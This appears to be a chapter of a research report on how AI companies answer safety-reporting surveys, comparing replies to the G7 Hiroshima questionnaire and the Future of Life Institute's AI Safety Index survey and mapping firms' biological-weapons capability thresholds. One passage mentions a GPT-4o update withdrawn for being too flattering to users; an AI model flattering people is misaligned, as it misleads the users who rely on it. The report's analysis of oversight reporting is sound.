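A small change of wording can make people more likely to question what a familiar term means. In a web survey that asked "How many people live in this house?", respondents clicked for the definition in 25 per cent of ambiguous cases. When an added sentence said that the count included live-in servants, which was irrelevant to the households in the experiment, the rate rose to 43 per cent, apparently because the detail suggested that "live in" was less simple than it looked. The rate did not rise when the added sentence resolved the respondent's own case.

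Respondents can have trouble applying a definition even after reading it. Schober et al. (2018), in *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, returned to the tobacco questions with 131 interviews and found that clarifying a term with the interviewer did not always correct the misunderstanding. Definitions also contain words that need interpreting. The *Oslo Manual* counts a product as an innovation if it is "significantly improved", but firms have no common standard for what counts as significant.

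The problem is worse when a firm has organised its work around a different term. One banker told Houghton and King that "AI risk management" felt right because the bank already managed many other risks, and called "AI assurance" "too woolly". Even if a form defines AI assurance carefully, someone at this bank still has to work out which parts of the risk department's work fit the definition. The companies that reported American figures to the Bureau of Economic Analysis had the same difficulty when the bureau's rules for combining subsidiaries differed from the ones they used in their own accounts.

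Sometimes the records lack the information needed to apply a definition. Suppose a questionnaire defines external safety testing as testing by people who receive no money from the company. Alder's records list every test and the name of the organisation that ran it, but payments are in another department's accounts. The policy manager can either spend a day matching tests to payments or guess.

The World Bank's analysts therefore recommend asking firms to describe what they introduced and how it differs from what they had before. Some surveys in Canada and Australia leave out the word "innovation" and ask about changes to the business. For external safety testing, the equivalent would be to ask who examined the model, for how many days and who paid, so that companies would not have to decide what "external" means. Alder would report a government institute, five weeks and no payment, and Birch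 a contractor, two days and a fee.

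## How companies answered the G7 Hiroshima questionnaire

Most questions in the Hiroshima questionnaire ask organisations to describe what they do. The OECD left each organisation to decide whether to describe the whole company or one model, systems it built or bought, and current practices or plans for next year. Organisations chose differently, so their reports are hard to compare even when they are clearly written.

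### The form and its pilot

The questionnaire came out of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), talks on generative AI that the leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, launched at a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That December, G7 ministers adopted a package that included a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include assessing risks throughout a system's life, publishing its limitations and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor who applies the code.

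The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* turns the code's 11 actions into 39 questions in seven parts. The parts cover risk identification (eight questions), risk management and information security (eight), public documentation (five), governance and incidents (eight), labelling of AI-generated content (two), safety research (four), and benefits to society (four). Business at OECD, which represents industry at the OECD, describes the aim as "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025).

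An organisation has to answer every question and confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that every question has an answer and that the links work, but they don't check whether the answers are true.

Some of the 39 questions have several parts. Question 1e covers whether a company uses metrics to evaluate risks, whether outsiders can report problems to it and whether it rewards those who do. Question 2g, on security, contains eight questions, the last of which is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company can write two informative paragraphs and still leave half of the eight unanswered. If its answer doesn't mention insider threats, a reader can't tell whether the company has no programme to detect them or didn't address that part of the question.

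Between 9 July and 6 September 2024, the OECD tested a draft of the questionnaire with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including model developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) states that the OECD gathered feedback and presented results to the G7 on 18 September, but it does not include the questions put to participants or their replies. It lists the work planned for the rest of the year: comparing the draft with other reporting frameworks, cutting duplication, building an online form and creating a brand for participants.

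Those changes would make the form easier to complete, but they don't address whether two companies understand a question in the same way. Researchers can easily miss differences in interpretation during a pilot unless they also ask respondents what they took each question to mean, as in a cognitive interview.

### What the first reports covered

The OECD launched the form on 7 February 2025, and reports kept arriving all year, so published counts of the first round differ. There were 19 reports at the end of April, 20 on 28 May, 24 on 18 November and 25 on 29 December, going by the dates on the OECD's list.

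The most detailed outside analysis is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. It covers the 24 reports available in late November and also draws on 110 survey responses from people who work on AI and interviews with some of those who had designed or used the form.

Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in Korea. The OECD set no page limit, and Bogen and colleagues list reports ranging from 9 pages, for a German consultancy, to 60, for Microsoft. Half of the reports had 17 pages or fewer.

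Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. The chance that two reports picked at random have the same scope is (13 × 12 + 10 × 9)/(24 × 23), or 45 per cent. The difference in scope matters most when a company tests some models more than others. If it tested its largest model for three months and its smaller ones for a day each, a report about the largest model would describe three months of testing, while a report about the company might describe only a policy of testing every model.

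Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which put into use systems that others may have built. The other ten combined the two roles or took another approach. A developer can explain how it filters training data, but a deployer may only know what its supplier has disclosed. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Scoring those sections as zero would penalise it for lacking practices it had no reason to adopt.

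Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate practices in force from plans and trials. For example, Alder and Birch could both write, in the present tense, "We red-team our models before release". Alder may have done so for two years, while Birch's founder approved the policy only last month and the company has released nothing since. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions red-team assessments that "may also be carried out periodically", which could describe a monthly routine or an option not yet used.

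Organisations rarely gave figures such as the date of the last test or the share of attacks that succeeded, though a few of these would often be enough to compare their practices. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions. Many begin "Does your organization", and companies tended to reply that they had, for example, a privacy policy, without explaining how they keep personal details out of training data.

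These gaps also affect conclusions about groups of companies. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first 20 reports. An accompanying post on the OECD's website, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, includes the finding that larger technology firms have more advanced ways of evaluating risk. Unverified reports cannot show how much of this difference arises because larger firms have more staff to document and describe their evaluations. The finding is still plausible, since these firms also have more money and more capable models.

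### Anthropic and OpenAI on the same questions

Anthropic and OpenAI build similar products and both submitted their reports on 15 April 2025. Their responses to four questions from the first part of the form show how differently two well-informed companies can answer the same questions.

| Question, shortened | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1c. How do you test whether a model is ready to leave development? | Refers to a section of its website | Describes red teaming by people and by software, and names outside organisations that tested its models |
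| 1d. Do you use incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks? | "yes" | "yes" |
| 1f. Do you use independent outside experts to assess risks, and how? | Refers to a section of its website | "Yes", with a reference to its answer to 1c |
| 1h. How do you work with others to reduce risks, in particular systemic ones? | Refers to a section of its website on sharing information about threats | Describes work on child protection, elections, impact research and partnerships with governments |

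In answer to question 1c, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o before its launch. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly directs readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a part of its website. Of its 39 answers, 36 refer the reader to another page. The report is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's.

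The pages Anthropic links to may contain as much as OpenAI's answers, so the difference between their responses isn't evidence that OpenAI tested its models more thoroughly. A grader who scores only the text on the OECD's site would put OpenAI far ahead. A grader who follows the links may not see what the company originally cited, since a company can rewrite its website at any time and an answer from April 2025 may now lead to text from a year later. Bogen and colleagues therefore recommend that companies answer within the form, even if they have to copy the text from elsewhere. A third of the 24 organisations used links extensively.

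The companies under the closest public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than they had the resources to provide. They already publish system cards and safety frameworks, and may prefer to refer readers to those carefully prepared documents.

The answers to 1d are identical and the least informative. The word "including" leaves it unclear whether a company that studies only its own incidents should answer yes. A company could also answer yes whether it has a team that reviews other companies' incidents every week or one engineer who reads about them in the news.

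Readers cannot tell from the answers to question 1h alone whether the two companies understood it differently or read it the same way and chose to emphasise different work. OpenAI's examples suggest that it read "systemic risks" broadly, to include harm to children and to elections, while Anthropic refers to information about threats.

### What the people who wrote the answers recalled

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations in April and May 2025. Their University of Tokyo working paper, *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), reports that many found "the intent of some questions was unclear and difficult to interpret" and were unsure how much detail to give. Some didn't know whether the OECD wanted company policy or facts about specific models, and some whose companies both develop and use AI didn't know which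 role to put first. Bogen and colleagues later found the effects of both uncertainties in the reports.

Companies also wrote for different readers, with some addressing governments or international organisations, some business customers, and some the general public, including students looking for a job. Many companies valued the exercise mainly because it made their own departments talk to each other. Reports for business customers tended to be more technical, so a company's choice of audience can affect how thorough its safety work appears. Ema and colleagues propose that every report begin by naming its intended readers.

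Some interviewees had mostly rearranged information that was already public, while others had to collect new data from colleagues. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for organisations that want to take part, includes an account by Koichi Takagi of KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company. KDDI gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the drafts, and executives approved the report. Drafting from public sources protects confidential information, but it leaves out any practice the company has never written about publicly, unless someone notices the omission and adds it.

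Ema and colleagues observed that organisations often used "safety", "quality" and "transparency" in different senses in their written reports. They don't say how often this happened, but the two American reports contain an example. In its answer to question 1a, OpenAI lists transparency among the risks it monitors and describes it as how well users and others can understand a system. Anthropic uses the word for its Transparency Hub, a collection of published information about the company and its models. A company could do well on one kind of transparency and badly on the other.

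The interviews are better evidence that respondents were confused than of how their confusion changed the answers. They lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company, or about a minute for each of the form's 39 questions. Some ran out of time, and some covered several companies at once. In a few cases the only interviewee was the head of a company's Japanese branch. The researchers asked about the benefits of the form, incentives to take part and whether outsiders could verify the reports. The interviews took place after the companies had submitted their answers, so respondents could recall questions that had puzzled them but not difficulties with questions they had misread without noticing.

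All 11 companies interviewed were large, and seven were Japanese. The eight that the researchers couldn't interview included Anthropic and all five small and medium-sized organisations among the first 19. Those five may well have found the form harder, since they are less likely to employ policy specialists.

### Flexibility and ranking

Some interviewees thought the vagueness was useful. The OECD defined "advanced AI systems" broadly, so companies could report on small language models, AI agents or products built with someone else's model. A form written for developers of the largest models would have been of little use to a telecoms operator, and even less to a school. However, one participant thought the reports needed some consistency for people to take them seriously.

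Flexibility can also discourage organisations from responding. Bogen and colleagues heard that deciding what to include and how to present it takes time that small companies may not have. Clear instructions and fewer irrelevant questions could make the form easier to answer and the answers easier to compare. But these aims conflict when the OECD has to choose one set of questions for very different organisations, or when a company would rather not report at all than publish a detail that its competitors could use.

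Ranking caused more disagreement. On 3 June 2025, the Tokyo researchers met with most of their interviewees, government officials and academics, and showed them a set of criteria with a sample ranking. Some participants objected strongly. *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives two of the reasons, that rankings could punish honesty and that they could discourage participation. If Alder admits that a safeguard is unfinished and Birch doesn't mention that its own is too, a scorer may well mark Alder down. Ema and colleagues also warn that companies would learn to write reports that score well. They base this on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

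Bogen and colleagues argue, however, that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting them if outsiders cannot see that they are better than its competitors'. They also note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. Some of the people who objected in Tokyo represented companies that a ranking would have covered.

Comparison is hard to avoid. Ema and colleagues say in their handbook that the reports are not for ranking companies, but they also recommend them to businesses vetting suppliers, and a business that uses two reports to choose between suppliers is ranking them. The objection about honesty is strongest when scores come from unverified text, as they would here, because a company can then gain by leaving things out. The objection would be weaker if someone checked the answers and if leaving something out lowered a company's score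 as much as admitting a weakness.

### Version 2.0

The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has separate routes for model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each sees the questions most relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) explains in its guide for new participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, that the questionnaire keeps its seven parts but changes some questions and adds multiple-choice answers alongside free text.

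Separate routes should ease one of the main problems of the first round, because readers can compare developers with other developers. In its announcement, the OECD does not mention a similar change for respondents' choice between describing a company and describing a model.

Multiple-choice answers are easier to count, but two companies can still tick the same option for different practices. Free text helps only if companies use it to explain what they ticked. The new format also makes it harder to follow one company over time. If a company wrote three paragraphs in 2025 and ticked four boxes in 2026, a reader may not be able to tell whether its practice has changed.

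Several participants had asked for a shared glossary, and the Japanese guide contains one. It defines a red team as an organised group with permission to imitate an attacker against a company's security. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, for experts who also probe a model for many kinds of unwanted behaviour. Some of the 100 people who tested GPT-4o might not count as red teamers under the guide's definition.

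The OECD asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analytical review. On 30 November, its list of submissions contained 35 reports, already more than in the first round. Of these, 31 were dated 2 October and four were from November. Ten of the 35 came from France, which had none in 2025. At least 15 of the 25 earlier participants had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

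The more structured form has evidently not deterred organisations, but it may not have caused the increase in participation. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, by which time more than 50 organisations had already pledged to take part. Participation has also not grown much among developers of the most capable models. Meta and Mistral both helped to shape the original form, and Mistral had pledged a report, but neither company had one on the list in either round.

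## How companies answered the AI Safety Index survey

The AI Safety Index survey consists mostly of tick-box questions, while the Hiroshima questionnaire consists mostly of questions that call for written paragraphs. The survey answers fit into a table with one column per company, but they are harder to compare than the table suggests, because some companies ticked boxes that did not match their own notes and others left the boxes empty and wrote text.

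### The form and the five replies

The Future of Life Institute emailed the survey for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index to nine companies on 20 April 2026. The survey has 35 questions: 16 on whistleblowing, seven on testing by outsiders before a model's release, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The institute asked companies to tick the option that best fits what they currently do. Companies could add explanations and links, and could skip questions that were difficult or inconvenient to answer.

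Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The questions on outside testing concern each company's most capable public model, but the form lists models that several companies had already replaced, such as GPT-5 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google. It lists no model for Mistral. OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5 instead, Google answered about Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic linked to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing but did not name a model, so its answer could refer to GLM-4.6, the model on the list, or to a newer one.

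The companies may have seen questions that named different models from those in the Future of Life Institute's report. Anthropic's completed copy of the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), from the previous edition, names Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3. The report on that edition has the same questions but names Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 instead.

The table of 2026 answers also contains misprints. In one row, OpenAI's column repeats Google's note about Gemini 3.1 Pro word for word. In another, Anthropic's column contains a passage that begins "Meta maintains a comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy". These errors arose after the companies sent their answers, a stage that the eight-step model of the response process does not cover. If the graders used the same table, they may have judged OpenAI partly on Google's answer.

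### Outside testers and money

The institute asks whether a company commissioned independent organisations, defined as those with "no financial/governance ties to your company", to test the model for dangerous capabilities before release. Four companies ticked yes and Z.ai ticked no. In 2026 the institute added a question about how independent each tester was, but only Google's and OpenAI's answers appear in the table.

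Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. It wrote that it pays testers for their time, that the payments do not depend on their conclusions, and that it checks their independence through a "due diligence process". On a strict reading of "no financial ties", testers paid by Google do not count, so Google should have ticked yes only if it also had an unpaid tester.

OpenAI gave one list of testers with no financial ties to it and another of testers with no governance ties. The first list includes the American and British government institutes and METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio appear only on the second, which implies that they have financial ties to OpenAI. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to break the model's safeguards, are on neither list. OpenAI also gives testers free API credits as needed, but does not count these as a financial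 incentive because testers use them mainly for the tests.

OpenAI's "yes" is justified even on the strict reading, because the two government institutes tested GPT-5.5. METR can't be cited as support, since it chose not to evaluate that model directly.

Meta named eight testers, including Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a 49 per cent stake in June 2025, a much larger financial tie than a fee. Meta's answer of yes may still be correct if one of the other seven had no ties to it, but the table shows no answer from Meta on independence.

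These answers show that companies list paid testers under a heading meant for testers without financial ties, but not why they do so. A respondent at Google may have taken "financial ties" to mean shares or loans, skipped the words in brackets, or noticed them and considered them unreasonable. Z.ai's "no" is equally hard to interpret, because the company may have had no outside tests, or may have had some and applied the definition strictly.

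The form also made counts of ticked boxes less reliable. OpenAI's recorded answer on tester independence was that one or more testers had "financial, governance, or other dependencies" not covered by the other options. OpenAI explained that the form had selected this automatically when the company typed in the text box.

Even so, the added question produced useful information. In July 2025, before the survey included it, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) only that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". OpenAI's answer for the December 2025 edition did not mention payment. The detail in its 2026 answer probably reflects the new question rather than a change in whom OpenAI pays.

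### The version tested and the version released

Developers often keep adjusting a model during safety testing, so the released version may behave differently from the tested one. The institute asks whether the two were the same and offers three options:

1. Yes.
2. No, but the model's documentation describes all further changes.
3. No, and the documentation does not describe them explicitly.

Google chose the second option. It wrote in its note that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes", meaning a little extra training, and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. That description fits the third option better. Google defended its choice by citing the fuller report it had released with Gemini 3.0 Pro, the most recent model it considers a "new" flagship under its safety framework.

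Whether Google ticked the right box therefore depends on which model counts as its "latest flagship model". If it is Gemini 3.1 Pro, the box is wrong. If it is Gemini 3.0 Pro, the box may be right, but then the admission in the note is about a different model. Google had answered the questions on outside testing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its column covers more than one model. In its answer, Google also doesn't explain what the extra training changed or whether it could have affected the test results.

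Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered yes without explanation. They may have released exactly what they tested, or they may have made changes they thought too small to mention. OpenAI's earlier answers show that a yes can also cover partial retesting. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded a yes from OpenAI, which explained that it had tested an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. A stricter respondent would have answered no, because any manual tests apparently covered only the earlier version.

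For the December 2025 edition, OpenAI again ticked yes, but this time it wrote that it had run all the internal evaluations in the system card on the final checkpoint. Its practice seems to have become more thorough between o3 and GPT-5, although it gave the same answer both times. OpenAI's answer for 2026 is unknown because of the misprint.

A reader who compares only the ticks would rank Google below the other companies on this question. That ranking may well be fair, but Google is also the only company that disclosed a change.

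### What counts as fully implemented

The institute also asks how far each company has implemented its safety framework. The four options range from no published framework to "fully implemented", which means that all the framework's policies, processes and technical safeguards are in operation. Google chose "fully", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially", OpenAI chose "in progress", and Z.ai said it had not published an official framework.

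In its note, Google claims only that everything "required by the policy and the risks we have detected" is in operation. This qualification matters because safety frameworks usually tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and a company does not need the safeguards for a threshold that none of its models has reached.

Suppose a framework describes ten safeguards, the company's current models require four of them, and all four are working. If the company counts only the required safeguards, as Google did, it has implemented four out of four and can tick "fully". Someone who counts every safeguard in the framework would get four out of ten and tick "in progress".

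OpenAI did not explain its choice in 2026. For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, it had ticked the same option and added that its safeguards for high biological and chemical risk were in place and had first gone into use with ChatGPT Agent that July. It also wrote that none of its models had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and that it expected to revise the framework before one did. OpenAI may therefore have ticked "in progress" because it was counting work on levels its models had not reached, or it may have been late with safeguards it already needed.

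Anthropic and Meta chose the option that includes an invitation to say which elements are missing and when they will be ready, but neither company did so in its published answer. "Substantially" means most of the elements are in place, which could be six out of ten or 99 out of 100.

### Emergency response in ticks and in text

The survey lists five elements of an emergency response capability and asks companies to tick those they have. Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI and Anthropic ticked only "Other"; OpenAI added several paragraphs of explanation, and Anthropic linked to three sources. The table shows no answer from Google or Meta. Counting only the ticked elements would give Z.ai a score of five and every other company zero.

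OpenAI's text describes some of the same things, though not in the form's terms:

| Element, shortened | Z.ai, July 2025 | Z.ai, 2026 | OpenAI's text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can return all users to an earlier model within 12 hours; tested in the past year, including on internal use | Ticked | Ticked | Can do so globally and did in 2025; gives no time limit |
| Can quickly restrict a model's functions; tested in the past year, including on internal use | Ticked | Ticked | Can do so; mentions no test |
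| Held a live drill in the past year | – | Ticked | Not mentioned |
| Has a written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a round-the-clock roster | Ticked | Ticked | Formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads, on-call rotations |
| Has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for specific risks | Ticked | Ticked | Not mentioned |

A lenient grader could credit OpenAI with three of the five elements, and a strict grader with none, because each element combines several conditions and OpenAI did not confirm in its text that it meets all of them for any element. For example, a company that can withdraw a model within 12 hours, and has tested this on its public products but not on internal use, meets most of the first element but cannot truthfully tick it.

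The time limits may have mattered too. OpenAI's example is an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, which it withdrew in April 2025. In both 2025 editions, OpenAI wrote that this had happened "within the last year", but in 2026 it wrote "last year", which suggests someone noticed the event was leaving the form's twelve-month window. OpenAI's answer does not show whether this is why it avoided the box.

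Z.ai's ticks are clearer but come with no dates, documents or names. They show what Z.ai was willing to state, but not how well its plan would work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers do more than count ticks, but they gave Z.ai some credit, and the institute's summary mentions its "meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

Companies can give imprecise answers even to precisely worded questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) avoids most of the confusion that Alder and Birch had about logging by asking whether the company logs "all inputs and outputs from internal use" and keeps them for at least 30 days. In July 2025, Z.ai and xAI ticked this option. OpenAI wrote "See answer to Q24, above", but that answer was about models with Critical capability and did not mention logging. For the December edition, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards depend on the product, the type of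 harm and the use case.

In 2026 OpenAI again referred to Q24, but the institute had added a question about testers' independence, so the question OpenAI meant was now Q25. OpenAI had probably copied its old reply, much as respondents to the BE-605 worked from the previous quarter's form. Its answer to Q25 was more informative than before. OpenAI described a system that reads the full conversations of its internal coding agents and raises alerts, but didn't say how long it keeps the conversations.

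### An objection to the wording

Companies rarely reveal what they think of a survey question, but OpenAI did in its answer about retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute lists seven forms of retaliation, such as dismissal and blacklisting, and asks which ones the company's policy "explicitly" prohibits.

OpenAI replied that its policy forbids retaliation. It said that, "[n]otwithstanding the way this question is worded", the law already treats dismissal, demotion, bad reviews, and cuts in pay or benefits as retaliation, so the policy covers them. It added that the policy expressly addresses harassment.

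The institute asks what the policy's text says, while OpenAI describes the policy's legal effect. A general ban may protect employees against forms of retaliation that a list omits, but an employee without a lawyer will find it easier to rely on a list that names the threat they face. A company with a short, broad policy and one with a long, specific policy could offer the same protection but get very different scores on this question.

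The number of forms that OpenAI prohibits depends on how one counts:

- Zero, if only the ticks in the 2026 table count.
- One, if the policy must name the form and OpenAI's note is complete, since harassment is the only one that it says the policy expressly addresses.
- Four, if the three forms that OpenAI considers covered by law also count.
- Seven, if OpenAI's ticks from July 2025 still hold.

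In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded ticks from OpenAI for all seven forms, together with the same objection. The next two editions include the objection but no ticks, although neither the question nor OpenAI's explanation had changed. OpenAI may have decided that ticking the boxes contradicted its objection, or the institute may have lost the ticks when compiling the table. Nothing in the answers suggests that OpenAI started to tolerate retaliation.

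The objection is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI read the question closely and disagreed with its premise, but the other companies may have read it differently. A respondent elsewhere may have ticked all seven boxes because their company's policy lists them, or because a general ban seemed to cover them.

### When an answer changes between editions

In the form for the December 2025 edition, the institute told companies that it had kept its questions the same so that answers would be comparable over time. The drawback is that it has used the retaliation question twice since OpenAI objected to it in July 2025. The institute handled outside testing better in 2026, when it kept the old question and added a new one after it.

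Even when a survey question keeps the same wording, a changed answer may not mean a changed practice. In both 2025 editions, Z.ai ticked that it had published a safety framework and was implementing it. In 2026 it ticked that it had not published one yet. The 2026 answer is probably a correction, because the December 2025 report was already urging Z.ai to publish its full framework, which suggests that it had never been public. But comparing the answers alone would make it look as if Z.ai's practices had got worse.

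Z.ai's answers about outside testing also changed. In July 2025 it ticked yes, but its explanation described a plan to share its model with independent organisations. Yet in the follow-up questions it reported that an outside tester had had access for more than three weeks. In December it ticked yes again and named CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. In 2026 it ticked no. Its practice may have changed, or a new respondent may have decided that a general safety check by a state institute was not what the question meant.

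Even numerical answers can be hard to compare. The institute asks how many full-time technical staff work on safety research. Z.ai called this confidential in July 2025, gave a figure of 20 to 30 in December, and wrote "10+" in 2026. The December figure covered three teams, including the one that does the later stages of training, while the 2026 figure covered a single "Safety Center", so the two figures don't show whether Z.ai lost safety staff. No other company gave a number in 2026, so staffing can't be compared across companies for that year either.

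xAI's answers on whistleblowing moved in opposite directions. In July 2025, it reported that investigators needed management's approval to open a case and that the policy covered four of the five listed kinds of concern. In December, investigators could open cases on their own and hire outside experts without approval, but the policy covered only violations of the law. The company may have rewritten its policy in those five months. Its policy is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it did or whether someone else had filled in the form.

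OpenAI's list of people protected from retaliation is a more convincing case of change. In 2025 it consisted of employees and contractors. In 2026 OpenAI added research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower, and it linked to a different policy document. Readers can compare the two documents to see whether the policy changed. Z.ai reported a drill in 2026 but not in July 2025. This is a plausible change too, because a drill is a single event that happens at a particular time, though Z.ai did not say when.

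### What missing replies do to a comparison

The nine companies form 36 pairs, but only five companies replied to the survey, so only ten pairs have survey answers from both companies. Three companies answered on emergency response, which leaves three pairs, and only Google and OpenAI answered on the independence of testers, which leaves one. For the other pairs, a reader has to compare one company's survey answer with the other's public documents, or compare public documents alone.

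Missing replies also make totals uncertain. Four of the five respondents, or 80 per cent, said that they had commissioned independent testing. Among all nine companies, the number could be from four to eight, or 44 to 89 per cent, depending on the four that did not reply. This range assumes that the five answers are correct. System cards and other public documents can narrow the range, but the institute sends the survey because such documents leave gaps.

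Companies with weak safety practices have a reason not to reply to the survey, so those that do reply are not a random sample. The Future of Life Institute tries to encourage replies by giving companies credit for taking part. Its *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) listed OpenAI's comprehensive engagement with the survey among the things that distinguished the company.

The group of respondents changes from one edition to the next. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (Z.ai) were the only three of seven companies to reply in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic and Google joined them in December. In 2026 Meta replied for the first time in these three editions and xAI did not reply, so only OpenAI and Z.ai have answers in all three. Cumming (2025) announced the December results in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* and wrote that five companies had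 taken part in the survey "for the first time". December was the first time as many as five had replied, but three of them had already done so in July.

Changes in which companies answer the survey, and in what they say, can look like progress. The survey asks whether companies have a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, safe and under control. In December 2025, xAI answered no, Z.ai said it was working on one, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to published material. In 2026, all four companies with an answer in the table reported a plan, partly because the four included Meta instead of xAI, and partly because Z.ai now said it had an internal plan, as it had also said in July 2025.

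In 2026, Google and Z.ai both skipped the whistleblowing questions by choosing "No changes since last year", so their entries in the 2026 table are identical. However, Google had answered nearly all of these questions in the December edition and described its policy in detail, while Z.ai's earlier answer was "Prefer not to answer", which disclosed nothing about its policy.

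## Safety frameworks written in each company's own terms

The AI Safety Index survey has the same questions for every company, even if companies interpret them differently. In a safety framework, each company decides for itself which risks to cover, how many levels of danger to distinguish and what to call them, so anyone comparing two frameworks must first work out which passages correspond.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all set capability thresholds that cover help with biological weapons, so this risk is a good one for testing how well their frameworks can be compared.

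### Thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for "novel" weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets out the company's own policy, calls its two levels High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, calls the same levels Tier 2 and Tier 3.

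OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the first of these documents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But in September it still used the existing document's levels in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

The table uses Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. These versions may no longer be in force, since companies revise such documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

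| Threshold | Ability that triggers it | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Tests of Anthropic's choice, explained in a published risk report | Filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls, red-teaming, rewards for reported weaknesses, security controls |
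| Anthropic, novel weapons | Stands in for scarce world-class specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | As above | At least equally strong protections, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers |
| OpenAI, High or Tier 2 | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Tests with scores fixed in advance, then expert judgement | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
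| OpenAI, Critical or Tier 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help | As above | Safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | "Early warning" tests with an alert level | A reviewed argument for safety before release; protection of the model's weights |
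| Meta, High | Significantly helps towards a catastrophic scenario without fully enabling it | Analysis of scenarios and tests, compared with existing tools | No release until the risk is lower |
| Meta, Critical | Uniquely enables such a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | As above | Development stops |

The lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI match most closely. Both concern people with basic technical training, which Anthropic illustrates with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, but a model could cross one threshold and not the other. A model that helped a novice make a known toxin that could kill a dozen people would fit the wording of OpenAI's threshold, which sets no minimum scale of harm, although the company's general focus on severe harm might exclude it. It would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages".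 A model that helped a novice buy and spread a pathogen, but not make one, could cross Anthropic's threshold and miss OpenAI's, which mentions only creating the threat.

The higher thresholds overlap less. OpenAI's covers a model that can make an already regulated pathogen without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's would not, because the pathogen isn't new. The two companies also describe different disasters. OpenAI's example is a new agent comparable to those in the top risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, such as anthrax. Anthrax is deadly but hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a new agent like it could meet OpenAI's description and still fall far short of causing a pandemic.

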